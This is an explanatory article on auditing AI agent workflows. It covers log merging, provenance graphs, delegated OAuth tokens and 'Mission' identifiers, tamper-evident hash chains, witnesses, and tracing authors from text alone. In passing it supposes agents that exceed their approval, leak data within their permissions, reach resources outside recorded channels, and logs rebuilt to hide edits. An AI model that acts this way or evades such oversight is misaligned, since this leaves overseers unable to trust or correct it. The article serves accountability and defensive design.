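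She has to record the two events as unordered. The record then can't show whether Alice approved the draft before anyone received a notice, as the rule requires, which is Nian and colleagues' third result. If the orchestrator had waited for the approval before sending its request, a chain would run from the approval to the request and then to the notice, and she wouldn't need the clocks to order them. A company that cares about the order of two steps should make the second wait for a message from the first, and log that message.

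### Merging the logs

An auditor who has access to all nine log stores could merge them as follows.

1. Collect the entries that contain the task identifier. Search again with any trace identifiers, request identifiers or `taskId` values in those entries, and continue until nothing new turns up. Write down which search each custodian ran and which dates it covered.
2. Translate the entries into one schema, meaning one set of field names and formats. `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.provider.name` become a single field, and 12:50 in the workflow vendor's local time becomes 10:50 UTC. Kube Agentic Networking suggests using OpenTelemetry's own software to rename fields in this way. If a field has no real equivalent, leave it under its old name.
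3. Match identities. Alice's name, email address and employee number refer to one person, and the finance agent may have one name in the orchestrator's log and another in the database's. Note the evidence for each match. An account that several agents share can't stand for any one of them.
4. Link the entries, starting with the strongest evidence. Parent identifiers come first, then references such as a returned `taskId`, then matching fingerprints, and approximate times last. Label every link with its basis.
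5. Order the events by Lamport's relation. For pairs that it leaves open, use corrected times if the gap is larger than the possible error, and otherwise leave the pair unordered. If the links form a loop, so that an event comes before itself, at least one of them is wrong.
6. Mark conflicts. If the workflow log shows four notices and the company's mail server shows three, enter both counts with their sources.
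7. Keep the originals unchanged, with a fingerprint of each file, and have every line of the joined record point to the entry it came from.

Part of the result might look like this:

| Event | Logged time | Time in the joined record | Basis of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent sends the draft | 10:44:05.000 | 10:44:05.000 | Parent identifier |
| Document store receives it | 10:44:04.240 | 10:44:05.040, ± 0.040 s | Parent identifier |
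| Orchestrator requests the notices | 10:50:02.000 | 10:50:02.000 | Trace identifier |
| Workflow service sends the first notice | 12:50:03.400 local | 10:50:03.400, ± 0.800 s | Time only, because the queue dropped the header |

The last row is the weakest, and a reader can see that without repeating the work. If the auditor later learns that another orchestrator also sent the workflow service a request at 10:50, she can remove that one link, return to the original entries and leave the rest of the record unchanged. If she had overwritten the logged times or discarded the vendor's field names during the merge, she might have to ask the vendor for its log again, and the vendor might have deleted it by then.

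### From a list to a graph

The orchestrator divided Alice's task between two agents whose work was combined in the draft, but the joined record is still a list. The trace tree shows how the task was divided. It doesn't show how the work was combined, because each span has only one parent and the drafting agent's span sits beside the finance agent's, below the orchestrator's. Neither the list nor the tree shows that the drafting agent used the finance agent's figures.

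PROV, a family of W3C standards from 2013, describes this kind of history as a graph. It has three types of item. Entities are things such as documents and figures, activities are pieces of work, and agents are whoever bears responsibility for them. An agent in PROV can be a person, an organisation or software, so Alice counts as one. Each relation points from an item to something it depended on:

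| PROV relation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| `wasGeneratedBy` | Revenue figures | The finance agent's query |
| `used` | Drafting | Revenue figures |
| `used` | Drafting | Last quarter's packet |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | New packet | Drafting |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | Drafting | Drafting agent |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | Drafting agent | Alice |

Drafting has two `used` relations, one for each input, and could have more. An auditor who wants to know where the customer's credit terms came from can follow the relations back from the new packet to the revenue figures and last quarter's packet, and compare the text of each with the new packet. With a list, she would have to consider everything that happened before the agent saved the draft. The graph can also include what happens after the last call. When a committee member pastes a figure from the packet into an email, a `wasDerivedFrom` relation can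 connect the two even though no program called another.

PROV records use and derivation as separate relations, which helps an auditor avoid assuming that an agent's output derives from everything the agent read. The drafting agent may have opened last quarter's packet only to copy its layout. A `used` relation records that the agent read the packet, but the auditor needs further evidence, such as an identical paragraph, before she adds a `wasDerivedFrom` relation for the credit terms. If the finance agent's reply contained the same paragraph, the graph would show two possible sources, and she might not be able to tell which one the terms came from.

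The graph can also hold conflicting records. PROV lets an auditor group statements into a bundle and record who made them, so the graph can include both the workflow vendor's record of four notices and the mail server's record of three, each attributed to its source. Getting a record of the inputs is harder. A trace shows that the drafting agent called the document store, but someone has to configure the agent or the store to log which documents the agent read and which version of each.

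## How can the record show whose authority each step used?

The graph of the board packet has a line marked `actedOnBehalfOf` from the drafting agent to Alice. To draw that line, an auditor needs evidence that Alice approved the task and that the agent was working under that approval when it saved the draft.

She usually finds evidence of identity. The database accepted the finance agent's token for query 5511, but it would have accepted the same token whether the agent was working on her credit review or on something she had never asked for. This lack of a link between a valid identity and an approved task is called the attribution gap.

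### What a token records and what it omits

Under OAuth, an agent presents its access token to a resource server, the system that holds the data. The tokens discussed here are signed lists of named values called claims. The `sub` claim identifies the user, `client_id` identifies the program that obtained the token, `aud` identifies the resource server that should accept it, and `jti` identifies the token itself.

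Delegation requires another claim, called `act`, short for actor. RFC 8693, which the IETF published in 2020, defines it as part of a method called token exchange. Suppose the orchestrator has a token for Alice's request and delegates a query to the finance agent. The authorization server receives the orchestrator's token and proof of the finance agent's identity, then issues a new token in which `sub` is still Alice and `act` names the finance agent. If an agent passes the work on again, the server puts the earlier `act` inside the new one. In a token for the drafting agent's footnote checker, the outer `act` would name the checker and the inner one the drafting agent.

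An auditor can read part of the delegation chain from such a token without asking each vendor for its log, but she can't tell which task the token was for. On the morning when Alice asked for both a board packet and a credit review, the finance agent might have obtained these two:

| Claim | Token 50 | Token 51 |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Alice | Alice |
| `act` | Finance agent | Finance agent |
| `aud` | Finance database | Finance database |
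| `scope` | Read financial data | Read financial data |
| `jti` | 50 | 51 |

Either token 50 or token 51 was for the board packet, but nothing in either shows which. The drafting agent's token for the document store doesn't help, because it has no more in common with one than with the other.

McGuinness considers whether other parts of OAuth could fill the gap. A scope describes a permission but not the work it serves. A refresh token lets an agent obtain more access tokens, but doesn't commit anyone to a bounded, approved set of permissions. A consent record proves that Alice approved something, but doesn't govern what the agents do afterwards. An agent can keep using a token after Alice withdraws her approval, because nothing connects the token to that approval.

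### From Alice's request to a token

In an Internet-Draft dated 6 July 2026, McGuinness proposes that the authorization server keep a Mission for each approved task. The draft is an individual proposal and expires on 7 January 2027.

1. The orchestrator sends the authorization server a proposal, which must include a goal, the resources the task needs and an expiry time. It goes directly to the server, because someone could tamper with a proposal that passed through Alice's browser.
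2. The server checks the proposal and works out a list of permissions from it, called the Authority Set. It treats everything the orchestrator sent as untrusted.
3. The server confirms Alice's identity and shows her the permissions. Showing her only the goal would break the draft's rules, since the permissions determine what the agents can do.
4. Once Alice consents, the server creates the Mission and marks it active.
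5. The server puts the Mission's identifier in every access token it issues for the task.

Alice might approve these permissions, which come from McGuinness's own sample Mission for a board packet. The last column is an assumption.

| Resource | Action | Limit | Can the orchestrator delegate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance database | `query_financials` | Third quarter of 2026 | Yes, once |
| Document store | `create_doc` | Board-packet template, confidential | Yes, once |
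| Workflow service | `notify_reviewer` | Audit committee | No |

Each company decides how its server turns a proposal into permissions, so two servers could turn the same proposal into different permissions. If the orchestrator proposes exact permissions and the server only narrows them, the draft requires the same proposal and the same version of the company's policy to produce the same result, so an auditor can repeat the calculation. If a language model worked out the permissions from the words "prepare the board packet", the auditor may get a different result, and the draft recommends that the server keep the inputs and disclose this possibility.

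The Mission record contains the approved proposal, the permissions, the policy version and the times of creation and expiry. It names both the person the task serves and the person who approved it. It has room for only one approver, so a company that requires two would have to record the other elsewhere. After approval, only the record's state may change. The company must keep the record for the life of the Mission and for a further period that the company sets.

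The identifier is a long random string that the server never reuses. The address of the server that approved the Mission appears beside the identifier, so an auditor knows where to ask for the record. McGuinness's June essays call this address the origin, and the July draft calls it the issuer.

The server identifies the Mission from the authorization it issued when Alice approved the task, and must not rely on an identifier the agent supplies. This makes a Mission identifier harder to forge than a trace identifier, which any caller can put in a header.

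When the orchestrator delegates the query, the finance agent's new token has the same Mission identifier and no additional permissions. The agent must also prove that it holds its own cryptographic key, so another agent can't use a stolen token without that key. Because the example allows only one step of delegation, the server would refuse to issue a token to the drafting agent's footnote checker. The vendor could still run the checker inside the drafting agent's own system, where it might use the drafting agent's token and key. The delegation chain would then name the drafting agent but not the checker, because it lists only the agents that obtained tokens, which may not be all the agents that did the work.

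### When a Mission ends

In the July draft, a Mission is active, revoked or expired, and the server may issue tokens only while the Mission is active. In the June essays, a Mission could also be awaiting approval, rejected, suspended or completed. McGuinness has moved suspension and completion to an optional companion document.

Without that companion, a Mission can stay active after its task is finished. The sample Mission expires on 15 October. If the agents finish the packet on 6 October and nobody revokes the Mission, the orchestrator can keep obtaining tokens for nine more days. An auditor can't tell from the Mission's state when the work ended.

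Revocation doesn't cancel tokens that agents already hold. Suppose the drafting agent gets a five-minute token at 10:43 and Alice revokes the Mission at 10:45. The document store may accept the token until 10:48, unless it checks the Mission's current state with the authorization server. An auditor who finds a document saved at 10:47 should record that Alice had withdrawn her approval by then and that the revocation had not reached the store.

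Nobody can widen an existing Mission. Under another companion document, if the agents need data from the customer-management system and Alice agrees, the server creates a successor Mission. One task may therefore have two identifiers, and an auditor needs the link between them to trace the whole task.

### What the hashes prove

The June essays describe three hashes for detecting changes to what Alice approved. The July draft keeps two of them.

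| Hash in the June essays | In the July draft | What it covers | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| `proposal_hash` | Kept as `intent_hash` | The approved description of the task | That the permissions suit the task |
| `authority_hash` | Kept | The full list of permissions | That the agents stayed within them |
| `consent_rendering_hash` | Moved to an optional companion | The server's structured record of what it showed Alice | That the screen showed it correctly, or that Alice understood it |

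The server computes each of the two remaining hashes from the approved object, the server's address and a label for the object's type. It writes these in a standard form, so that any program starts from the same bytes, and calculates a SHA-256 hash. Including the address prevents someone from passing off another server's hash as this one's, and the label prevents confusion between a task and its permissions.

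Suppose that after the customer complains, someone changes "audit committee" in the Mission record to "audit committee and guests". The permissions no longer match their hash, so an auditor can detect the change. But an administrator who can edit the permissions can probably edit the hash beside them too. To catch that, the auditor needs an earlier copy that the administrator couldn't reach.

Each token contains an `authority_hash` that the record could use. But tokens last only minutes, and the draft recommends that resource servers log just the Mission identifier and the `jti`. A company would benefit from having those servers log `authority_hash` too. Tokens don't include `intent_hash` by default, so the company would need to keep a copy of it elsewhere.

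The permission hash can't replace the identifier. If Alice cancelled the board packet and later approved it again with identical permissions, both Missions would have the same `authority_hash`.

Without the third hash in the core, neither remaining hash would reveal that a faulty approval screen had shown Alice narrower permissions than the server recorded. When a Mission includes high-risk permissions, McGuinness recommends keeping evidence of what the screen displayed. Even the companion's hash would cover only the data behind the screen, not the image Alice saw.

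### Following one Mission through three resource servers

Suppose the board packet has the Mission identifier M7 and the credit review has M9. If every server logged the identifier and the `jti`, the relevant entries would look like this, with the actor taken from each token:

| Resource server | Entry | Mission | Token | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance database | Query 5510, credit terms | M9 | 50 | Finance agent |
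| Finance database | Query 5511, revenue | M7 | 51 | Finance agent |
| Document store | Draft created | M7 | 62 | Drafting agent |
| Workflow service | Four notices sent | M7 | 70 | Orchestrator |

The auditor gets Mission M7 from the authorization server and searches the three logs for its identifier. She excludes query 5510 because it belongs to M9. She then uses each `jti` to find the entry for that token in the authorization server's log, if the server kept one, and compares the logged actions with the permissions Alice approved.

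The revenue query, the new document and three of the notices fall within those permissions. The fourth notice went to someone outside the audit committee, so the orchestrator presented a token issued under Alice's Mission for something Alice hadn't approved. The auditor can now tell what Alice's approval covered, but she still doesn't know who supplied the address.

The workflow service might have prevented this notice. Under the draft, a resource server that supports Missions must refuse a request if it can't enforce one of the token's limits. But the broader `scope` claim permits notifying reviewers, so a service that reads only that claim might send all four notices. An auditor should therefore check whether the service supported Missions before deciding whether it malfunctioned.

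Limits can also expose an agent that uses the wrong token. If the finance agent used the board packet's token to request credit terms, the database could refuse the query because that token covers only third-quarter financial data. But if both tasks had the same permissions, the query would run and appear under the wrong Mission.

The auditor may not have this table, because the draft recommends logging the identifier and the `jti` but doesn't require it. The companion on Mission status, not this draft, defines how to retrieve a Mission by its identifier.

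### At the company's boundary

The vendor's workflow service might accept tokens only from the vendor's own authorization server. That server would then have to accept Alice's Mission and copy the Mission's identifier into a token it issues. The July draft leaves the procedure to a companion document on cross-domain use, which it cites by title and year, without the version number and date it gives for other Internet-Drafts.

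| What an auditor would want | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| One identifier in every token from the company's server | In the core of the July draft |
| The delegation chain in each token | An optional part of the July draft, dependent on another of McGuinness's drafts |
| A vendor's server that accepts the company's Mission | Left to a companion, for one boundary |
| A Mission that crosses several company boundaries in turn | Future work |
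| A record of the decision to allow each action | Left to a separate document on runtime enforcement |

Some information would be lost even at the first boundary. The credential that takes the Mission to another company contains no `act` chain, so the record of delegation starts over on the other side. If the drafting agent had asked for the notices, the workflow vendor's token would not show that the orchestrator had delegated to that agent, and an auditor would need the company's own log for that step. The auditor also has to ask the vendor which tokens its server issued under the Mission, because the company's server can't observe them.

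The proposal doesn't yet cover a second boundary, which would arise if the workflow vendor passed the notices to an outside email company with its own authorization server. The difficulty extends beyond Missions. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing ways of authorising software assume a single trust domain and few delegation steps. The August draft sets out the problem and requirements for a solution.

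### Other ways to connect authority to a task

AAuth, Hardt's new authorization protocol for agents, has its own version of a Mission. In *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), the agent proposes what it intends to do, and a service called the Mission Authority approves the proposal and may add to it. Every later authorization is checked against that Mission. AAuth also puts the audit in one place, whereas in McGuinness's design a resource server can decide from the token alone and keep the only record of its decision.

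Version 01 of the AAuth protocol includes Missions, so the blog post *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* withdraws an earlier criticism that AAuth had no clear place for lasting authority over a task. The two designs still aren't interchangeable. According to McGuinness, AAuth identifies a Mission by its approver and a value called `s256`, and a Mission is either active or terminated.

A task that used both protocols could have two Mission records. *Why a Mission Authority Server* proposes a separate server to hold one shared Mission for both protocols. An auditor would no longer have to work out whether two records concerned the same task, but would still have to match the Mission to the tokens and actions.

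An IETF working group is developing transaction tokens, which are short-lived and carry information about a chain of calls within one trust domain. They could help connect the services inside Alice's company, but each token belongs to one chain of calls and contains no lasting approval. When Alice continued the packet on Wednesday, her message would start a new chain. A transaction token could carry the Mission's identifier, but McGuinness lists a standard way to do that as future work.

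AI-Auth, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, explains how an agent proves its identity and how a user delegates authority to it. McGuinness builds on that model and notes that AI-Auth deliberately leaves open how to turn a task into permissions, record a person's approval of the task, and keep later tokens within that approval.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), a proposed companion to AI-Auth, would add stronger evidence about each action. (WIMSE is an IETF effort on identity for software.) It describes a signed record, called a permit, that commits to the exact bytes of the request the agent sent. For the fourth notice, a permit could prove which address was in the request. It would complement a Mission, which shows what Alice approved but doesn't preserve the request.

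### Who would have to adopt it?

A Mission is of little use to an auditor if only one server supports it. McGuinness's proposal lets companies start small, and resource servers may remain unchanged at the first level of the *Mission-Bound Authorization Capability Model*. Besides issuing tokens, the authorization server would still have to derive permissions, run approvals and keep records of tasks long after the tokens had expired.

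Leaving the resource servers unchanged can make the audit trail worse when agents delegate. In McGuinness's design, `client_id` always names the agent that Alice approved, which is the orchestrator, and only `act` names the finance agent. An older database that logs `client_id` and ignores `act` would record the orchestrator as the caller. With an ordinary exchanged token, it would record the finance agent, because `client_id` normally names the program that requested the token. The July draft warns against sending delegated tokens to such a server. A company with many agents should therefore update its resource servers' logging before those servers accept these tokens.

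Partial adoption could still help. If the company's server, database and document store supported Missions but the workflow vendor did not, the auditor could tie the query and the draft to Alice's approval but would have to match the notices using weaker evidence.

### Can companies use the identifier to follow a user?

The identifier that helps the auditor also lets companies compare their records. If the document store and the workflow service belonged to different vendors, they could see that both had worked on M7. The July draft accepts this drawback so that anyone with access to the logs can join them into one record.

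The extra exposure is probably small among servers that use the same authorization server, since their tokens already contain the same value for Alice in `sub`. M7 also shows that two actions belonged to one task. Across companies, where Alice may have different user names, a shared Mission identifier could reveal a connection the companies didn't know about.

One remedy is to give each server a different identifier for the same Mission. The June essays offer these pairwise identifiers to companies with stricter privacy needs, but the July draft postpones them because they make records harder to join. If the authorization server lost the table that matches the identifiers, an auditor could no longer tell that they refer to the same Mission.

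Every token for the Mission also contains the same `authority_hash`, which two companies could compare even if their tokens had different identifiers. A private version would have to change or remove the hash as well as change the identifier.

### Does an approved purpose justify each action?

Alice's approval shows which permissions she gave the agents, but it can't show that an agent used them for the board packet. The finance agent could fetch the third-quarter revenue and use it to answer another customer's question. The query would still have a valid token, the right Mission and an approved action.

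McGuinness would address part of this with the optional layer described in *What Runtime Enforcement Adds*. Before an important action, a separate service checks the request against the Mission and the resource's current policy, then records its decision. The service might refuse a query for the wrong quarter or a notice to the wrong person, but it would still allow the revenue query, because the agent had permission to run it. According to McGuinness, neither layer solves the further problem of checking an agent's stated reasons against the task.

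The permissions also can't control how information moves. The draft gives an example of a rule they can't express: an agent "may read secrets, may write documents, but not write secrets into documents". If Alice's Mission allowed the drafting agent to open last quarter's packet for its layout, the agent could copy a customer's credit terms into the new packet without exceeding any permission. An auditor could show that the Mission allowed both the reading and the writing, but she would have to compare the documents to find the leak.

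Alice's approval of the Mission also can't replace her later approval of the draft. The company requires her to approve the draft before the notices go out, but the draft doesn't exist yet when she approves the Mission. An example in the *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* includes the constraint "require user approval before sending", but the profile gives such text no standard meaning that a program can enforce. The company would still need a separate record of Alice's second approval.

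McGuinness acknowledges that some tasks are too open-ended to define well at the start, such as those given to research agents and to assistants whose work takes shape during a conversation. A broad Mission could still connect their records, but it would give little evidence of whether Alice would have agreed to a particular step.

### What if an agent doesn't use a token?

An agent may also be able to reach a resource without a token tied to a Mission. The finance agent might have an old database password in its settings, or an agent that controls a web browser might use Alice's existing login. A company can close some of these routes by having a resource server reject any token without a Mission. The July draft provides a setting that announces this requirement to clients, and it tells companies not to issue other tokens for such a resource unless they document the exception. The company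 would also have to disable the old password, because the token requirement doesn't affect logins that don't use tokens.

An auditor should therefore look at more than the entries marked M7. If the database ran 40 queries from the finance agent that morning and only 35 had a Mission identifier, she needs to account for the other five, because they could belong to the board packet even though a search for its Mission would miss them.

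That check works only where a resource server logs the access. If the drafting vendor had kept its own copy of last quarter's packet, the drafting agent could take the credit terms from that copy without using a token or contacting the company's document store. The Mission would show that the agent had permission to create the new document, and the only record of where the terms came from might be in the vendor's own log.

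## What can an auditor conclude when records are altered or missing?

If the credit terms came from the drafting vendor's own copy of last quarter's packet, the vendor controls the only log that could show it and has a reason to change that log before anyone asks to read it. An auditor needs to know whether a custodian has edited an entry and how much she can infer from a missing one. Cryptography helps a great deal in detecting edits, but for missing entries it often matters more whether someone else recorded the same event.

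### Three entries in a hash chain

Each entry in a hash chain contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Entry *i*, with content *e*ᵢ, has the fingerprint *h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. Suppose the workflow vendor's log has three entries about the board packet. The sample fingerprints have four characters instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 fingerprint.

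| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request received: notify the audit committee | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Notices sent to four addresses | 3fa1 | 8c27 |
| 3 | Job closed | 8c27 | d45e |

After the customer complains, an employee of the vendor deletes the outsider's address from entry 2. The auditor recalculates that entry's fingerprint and gets 19b0, which doesn't match the 8c27 in the log. If the employee had also replaced 8c27 with 19b0, entry 3 would still contain the old value, and the auditor would find the mismatch there.

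The employee can hide the edit by recalculating entry 3 as well. Its fingerprint changes from d45e to 77f2, and since no later entry contains d45e, the log is consistent again. In a longer log, the employee would just have to recalculate more entries. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' tool calls inside the operating system, reports that the hash-chain step of the system's audit log takes 0.73 microseconds. At that speed, the employee could rebuild a million entries in under a second.

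### Signatures and witnesses

The vendor can make the chain harder to rebuild after an edit by signing each entry with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. An intruder or employee who can edit the log but not use the key can't create valid signatures for the new entries.

The vendor itself still can. It drops entry 2, links the last entry to the first, recalculates the fingerprint and signs the result:

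| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request received: notify the audit committee | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Job closed | 3fa1 | 62b8 |

Both fingerprints are correct and both signatures are valid. The auditor might wonder why the vendor closed the job without sending anything, but she can't tell from this log that there was once an entry between these two. She also can't use signatures to detect an entry that was false from the start, such as one that lists three addresses when the service sent four notices.

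The timing of the signature also matters. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an existing log can't show that nobody changed it beforehand. If the vendor first signs its log when a complaint arrives six weeks after the task, the signature covers only what the log contained on that day.

An outside witness limits how much of its log the vendor can rebuild undetected. Suppose the vendor sends the witness the log's length and latest fingerprint every hour. At 11:00, the witness stores "three entries, d45e" without learning anyone's address. If the vendor later gives the auditor the two-entry version, the witness's record shows her that the log once had three. If the vendor instead gives her a log that has grown to 500 entries, she recalculates the chain through the third entry and compares the result with d45e.

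This shows the auditor that the log has changed, but not what the missing entry contained. If the vendor signed its 11:00 message, it can't easily claim that the witness invented the numbers.

The vendor could still drop an entry before the next hourly message. The notices went out at 10:50, so software designed to conceal certain notices would have ten minutes to do this, but an employee who decides to tamper when a complaint arrives days later would be too late. The witness should also record when an expected message fails to arrive. Tallam acknowledges that an attacker who steals the signing key or suppresses the hourly messages may escape detection.

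Tallam tested a simpler attack in 2,000 simulated trials, each of which deleted one randomly chosen record from a finished log. The hash chain alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions. Adding a periodic attestation of the latest fingerprint, which is what a witness would store, exposed all 2,000. The chain alone missed only deletions of the last record, because no later record refers to it.

The 88.2% detection rate depends mostly on how long the logs were. A random deletion goes undetected if it removes the last of *n* records, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so a miss rate of 11.8% suggests logs of about eight or nine records. With 1,000 records, the same test would miss 0.1% of deletions. The simulated attacker can't have rebuilt the chain, because an unsigned chain rebuilt correctly would have passed every time. Detection was perfect with attestations, which implies that they covered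 the last record in every trial, but a real attacker might act between two attestations.

Hash chains also complicate routine deletion. If the workflow vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, the surviving chain starts in the middle. According to Tallam, the vendor must either keep proofs for the deleted part or accept a date before which nobody can check the log's integrity. A Merkle tree allows such proofs. It combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results the same way until one fingerprint remains. The vendor could prove that an entry belonged to a million-entry log by supplying about 20 fingerprints.

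A vendor whose log also contains other customers' data could use this to prove that each entry it hands over for Alice's task came from the log the witness saw. This would not prove that the vendor had handed over all the entries for the task.

### Four levels of integrity and their cost

Nian and colleagues score protection on a scale from 0 to 3. The last column gives the scores for cases where the record keeper wants to hide something.

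| Level | Protection | What the keeper might still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Nobody can detect changes | Change anything |
| 1. Append-only | The system doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder entries | Edit the underlying storage, if the keeper controls it |
| 2. Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it | Rebuild the chain |
| 3. Signed | Outsiders can verify entries, or batches of entries, without relying on the original system | Rebuild the chain and sign it again |

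A higher level doesn't always include the protection of a lower one. Someone who keeps a hash chain in an ordinary editable file can delete an entry and rebuild the chain, which a working append-only system would prevent. The scale also has no level for witnesses, so a vendor could truthfully report level 3 for a log that it alone could rewrite. A company that asks its vendors about integrity should also ask who holds the signing key and who, outside the vendor, stores the log's latest fingerprint.

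Even modest protection for records seems rare. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record.

The added delay is too small to explain that. Aegis writes records at level 3, with a SHA-256 hash chain and digital signatures, and its median delay is 8.3 milliseconds. The delay was longer than 14.7 milliseconds for five per cent of calls and longer than 23.1 milliseconds for one per cent, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

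The 8.3 milliseconds includes extracting text from the call's arguments, a web request to Aegis, a search for signs of risk and a check against policy. Nian and colleagues don't give a separate figure for signing. The hash-chain figure from *Governed MCP* is about 11,000 times smaller, which suggests that chaining accounts for almost none of the delay. However, that system uses a different hash function, and its figure doesn't cover signatures.

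Aegis's mistakes may be a bigger problem for a company than its delays. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It makes these mistakes because it acts as a firewall, and a program that only kept records would avoid them. The researchers developed Aegis themselves and accept that independent tests would strengthen their case.

### When both ends keep a record

Every message between two systems gives an auditor a chance to compare two logs. For the orchestrator's request to the workflow service, there are four possibilities:

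| Orchestrator's log | Workflow vendor's log | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent | Request received | The service received the request, unless both custodians invented the entry |
| Request sent | No entry | The message got lost, the vendor omitted it, or the company invented it |
| No entry | Request received | The company omitted it, someone else sent it, or the vendor invented it |
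| No entry | No entry | There was no request, or both custodians omitted it |

When two parties' logs don't match, an auditor can tell that something is wrong but not whose log is wrong. Signed messages can settle many of these disputes. If the orchestrator signs its request and the workflow service keeps the signed copy, Alice's company can't plausibly deny having sent it. If the service returns a signed receipt, the vendor can't deny having received the request.

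Numbering messages helps an auditor notice missing records. If the orchestrator numbers its requests to the workflow service and the vendor's log jumps from 41 to 43, the auditor knows to ask about request 42, even if the orchestrator's log no longer contains it. To hide the request, the two custodians would have to remove it from both logs and renumber everything after it.

Comparing the content of the two entries could show who added the fourth address. The orchestrator's log contained no list of names, but if it had kept a fingerprint of the exact request, the auditor could ask the vendor for the request it received and check it against the fingerprint. If they matched, a request with three addresses would mean that the workflow service had added the fourth, while a request with four would mean that the address came from the company's side of the boundary.

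The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two custodians are independent. The finance agent's vendor and Alice's company each log one end of the revenue query, so neither can delete its record unnoticed without the other's help. But Alice's company controls both the chat interface and the orchestrator, so it could change its record of what Alice approved, and no supplier would have an entry to contradict it. A witness would be most valuable for that record, particularly to a customer suing the company.

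Exchanges with sub-agents could also be missing from the record. The drafting agent and its footnote checker belong to the same vendor, which could omit both agents' records of their exchange. The model provider might still have the text that the checker sent to the language model. The outsider who received the fourth notice also has a copy of it, and an investigator could ask her for it even if she appears in neither the orchestrator's logs nor the workflow vendor's.

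Companies can also serve as witnesses for each other. Each system could attach the latest fingerprint of its log to each message it sends, and the receiver would store both. If the workflow vendor later rebuilt its log, a fingerprint stored in the company's log would no longer match it. This adds a few dozen bytes to each message and doesn't require a separate witness. However, two companies with a shared interest in hiding something could still agree on a false history.

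### Can the surviving records limit what happened?

Suppose the drafting vendor refuses to open its log, and some of the events in it have no counterpart in other logs. Tallam argues that an auditor can still narrow down what the task might have done if the other records meet three requirements. Each record must be understandable by itself, including who delegated the work and what the policy service decided. Each must also have the links described earlier to its parents, children and siblings in the workflow. Finally, the records must let the auditor distinguish a missing record from an action that never occurred.

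The auditor arrives at a set of possibilities, or a bound. Let *E* be all the records of a task and *E*′ the ones she has. From *E*′ she works out Rec(*E*′), a set that must contain everything the task did and may also contain things it didn't do. As she obtains more records, the set may shrink but must never grow.

The board packet shows how permissions could supply such a bound. In Tallam's design, a record contains the whole delegation chain and the permissions each agent passed on, and no agent can pass on permissions it doesn't have.

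1. The auditor starts with the orchestrator's record, which names the drafting job as a child. She has no record of that job, so the drafting agent might have done anything the orchestrator could authorise, including querying the finance database.
2. She then obtains the record of the saved draft. It shows that the drafting agent could read the packet template and create one document, and nothing else. She can now rule out a finance query under that authority, whether by the drafting agent or by its footnote checker.
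3. If the vendor finally opens its log, she can replace the remaining possibilities with the actions it records.

The narrower the permissions were, the more useful the bound is. If the drafting agent could read the company's entire document store, the auditor would learn only that the agent might have read any of 40,000 documents. A bound that allows for every possible action would also satisfy Tallam's definition, because it contains everything the task did and never grows. Tallam separately proposes measuring how tight the bound is, which an investigator would care about most.

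The argument assumes that every action passes through the policy service that writes the records, that attackers cannot forge signatures or change finished records undetected, and that the policy service itself is trustworthy. An auditor can partly check the last assumption by rerunning a recorded decision. The same request, permissions, policy and session history should produce the same answer, so if the record shows an approval but the rerun produces a refusal, that suggests someone has tampered with the service.

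The requirement that every action pass through the service is the hardest to meet. Tallam lists seven points at which the service should observe an agent, from forming a plan to writing the final record. According to Tallam, all current agent software exposes tool calls, but little of it exposes the planning step, and support for the points between is inconsistent. The design also doesn't specify how several organisations would maintain one protected set of records, which Tallam lists as an open problem.

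A bound based on the records cannot safely exclude an action that bypasses the recorder. In the drafting job, the agent might only read the template and write the document, or it might also read the vendor's private copy of last quarter's packet, which requires no permission from Alice's company and leaves no record. Both cases leave the same records, so any method that relies on those records must produce the same bound for both. That bound must include reading the private copy, or it will be wrong in the second case.

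The same reasoning applies to every other unrecorded action the agent could have taken, such as sending the figures to a competitor. Including them all would make the bound nearly useless. The auditor can therefore say only that the drafting agent didn't exceed its permissions in any action that passed through the recorder, which is a much weaker claim than that it did nothing else. A company can strengthen the claim by running its agents where every outside connection passes through the recorder, but it usually can't do that for a vendor's agent on the vendor's machines.

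Tallam's trials don't test this problem. The reference implementation simulates the agents and the systems around them. For 1,000 synthetic workflows, the program reconstructed what happened from subsets of the records, and each reconstruction included every real action. That result is possible only if every action in the simulation left a record, or if the reconstruction allowed for actions that left none.

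The second result is harder to interpret. Tallam reports that the reconstruction "never shrank" as more records became available, in all 1,000 workflows, and presents this as confirmation of the definition. But the definition requires that the set of possibilities never grow, so the two agree only if the set stayed the same size throughout. Perhaps the program instead counted the actions it had confirmed, which would increase with more records. Until someone clarifies this, the trials are weak evidence, even for simulated workflows, that partial records narrow the possibilities.

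### Finding the authors when no logs survive

Sometimes an auditor has only the finished packet. *When Only the Final Text Survives* describes a method for identifying which agents wrote such a text. The method, implicit execution tracing, hides a faint statistical signal in the text each agent writes.

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. (The technical term is token, but these have nothing to do with access tokens.) For each piece, the model gives every candidate a score and then picks one, with higher scores more likely to win. Implicit tracing changes the scores slightly before the model picks:

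1. It shuffles the list of candidates into an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text.
2. It nudges the scores up or down in a pattern specific to that agent.
3. It restores the original order, and the model picks as usual.

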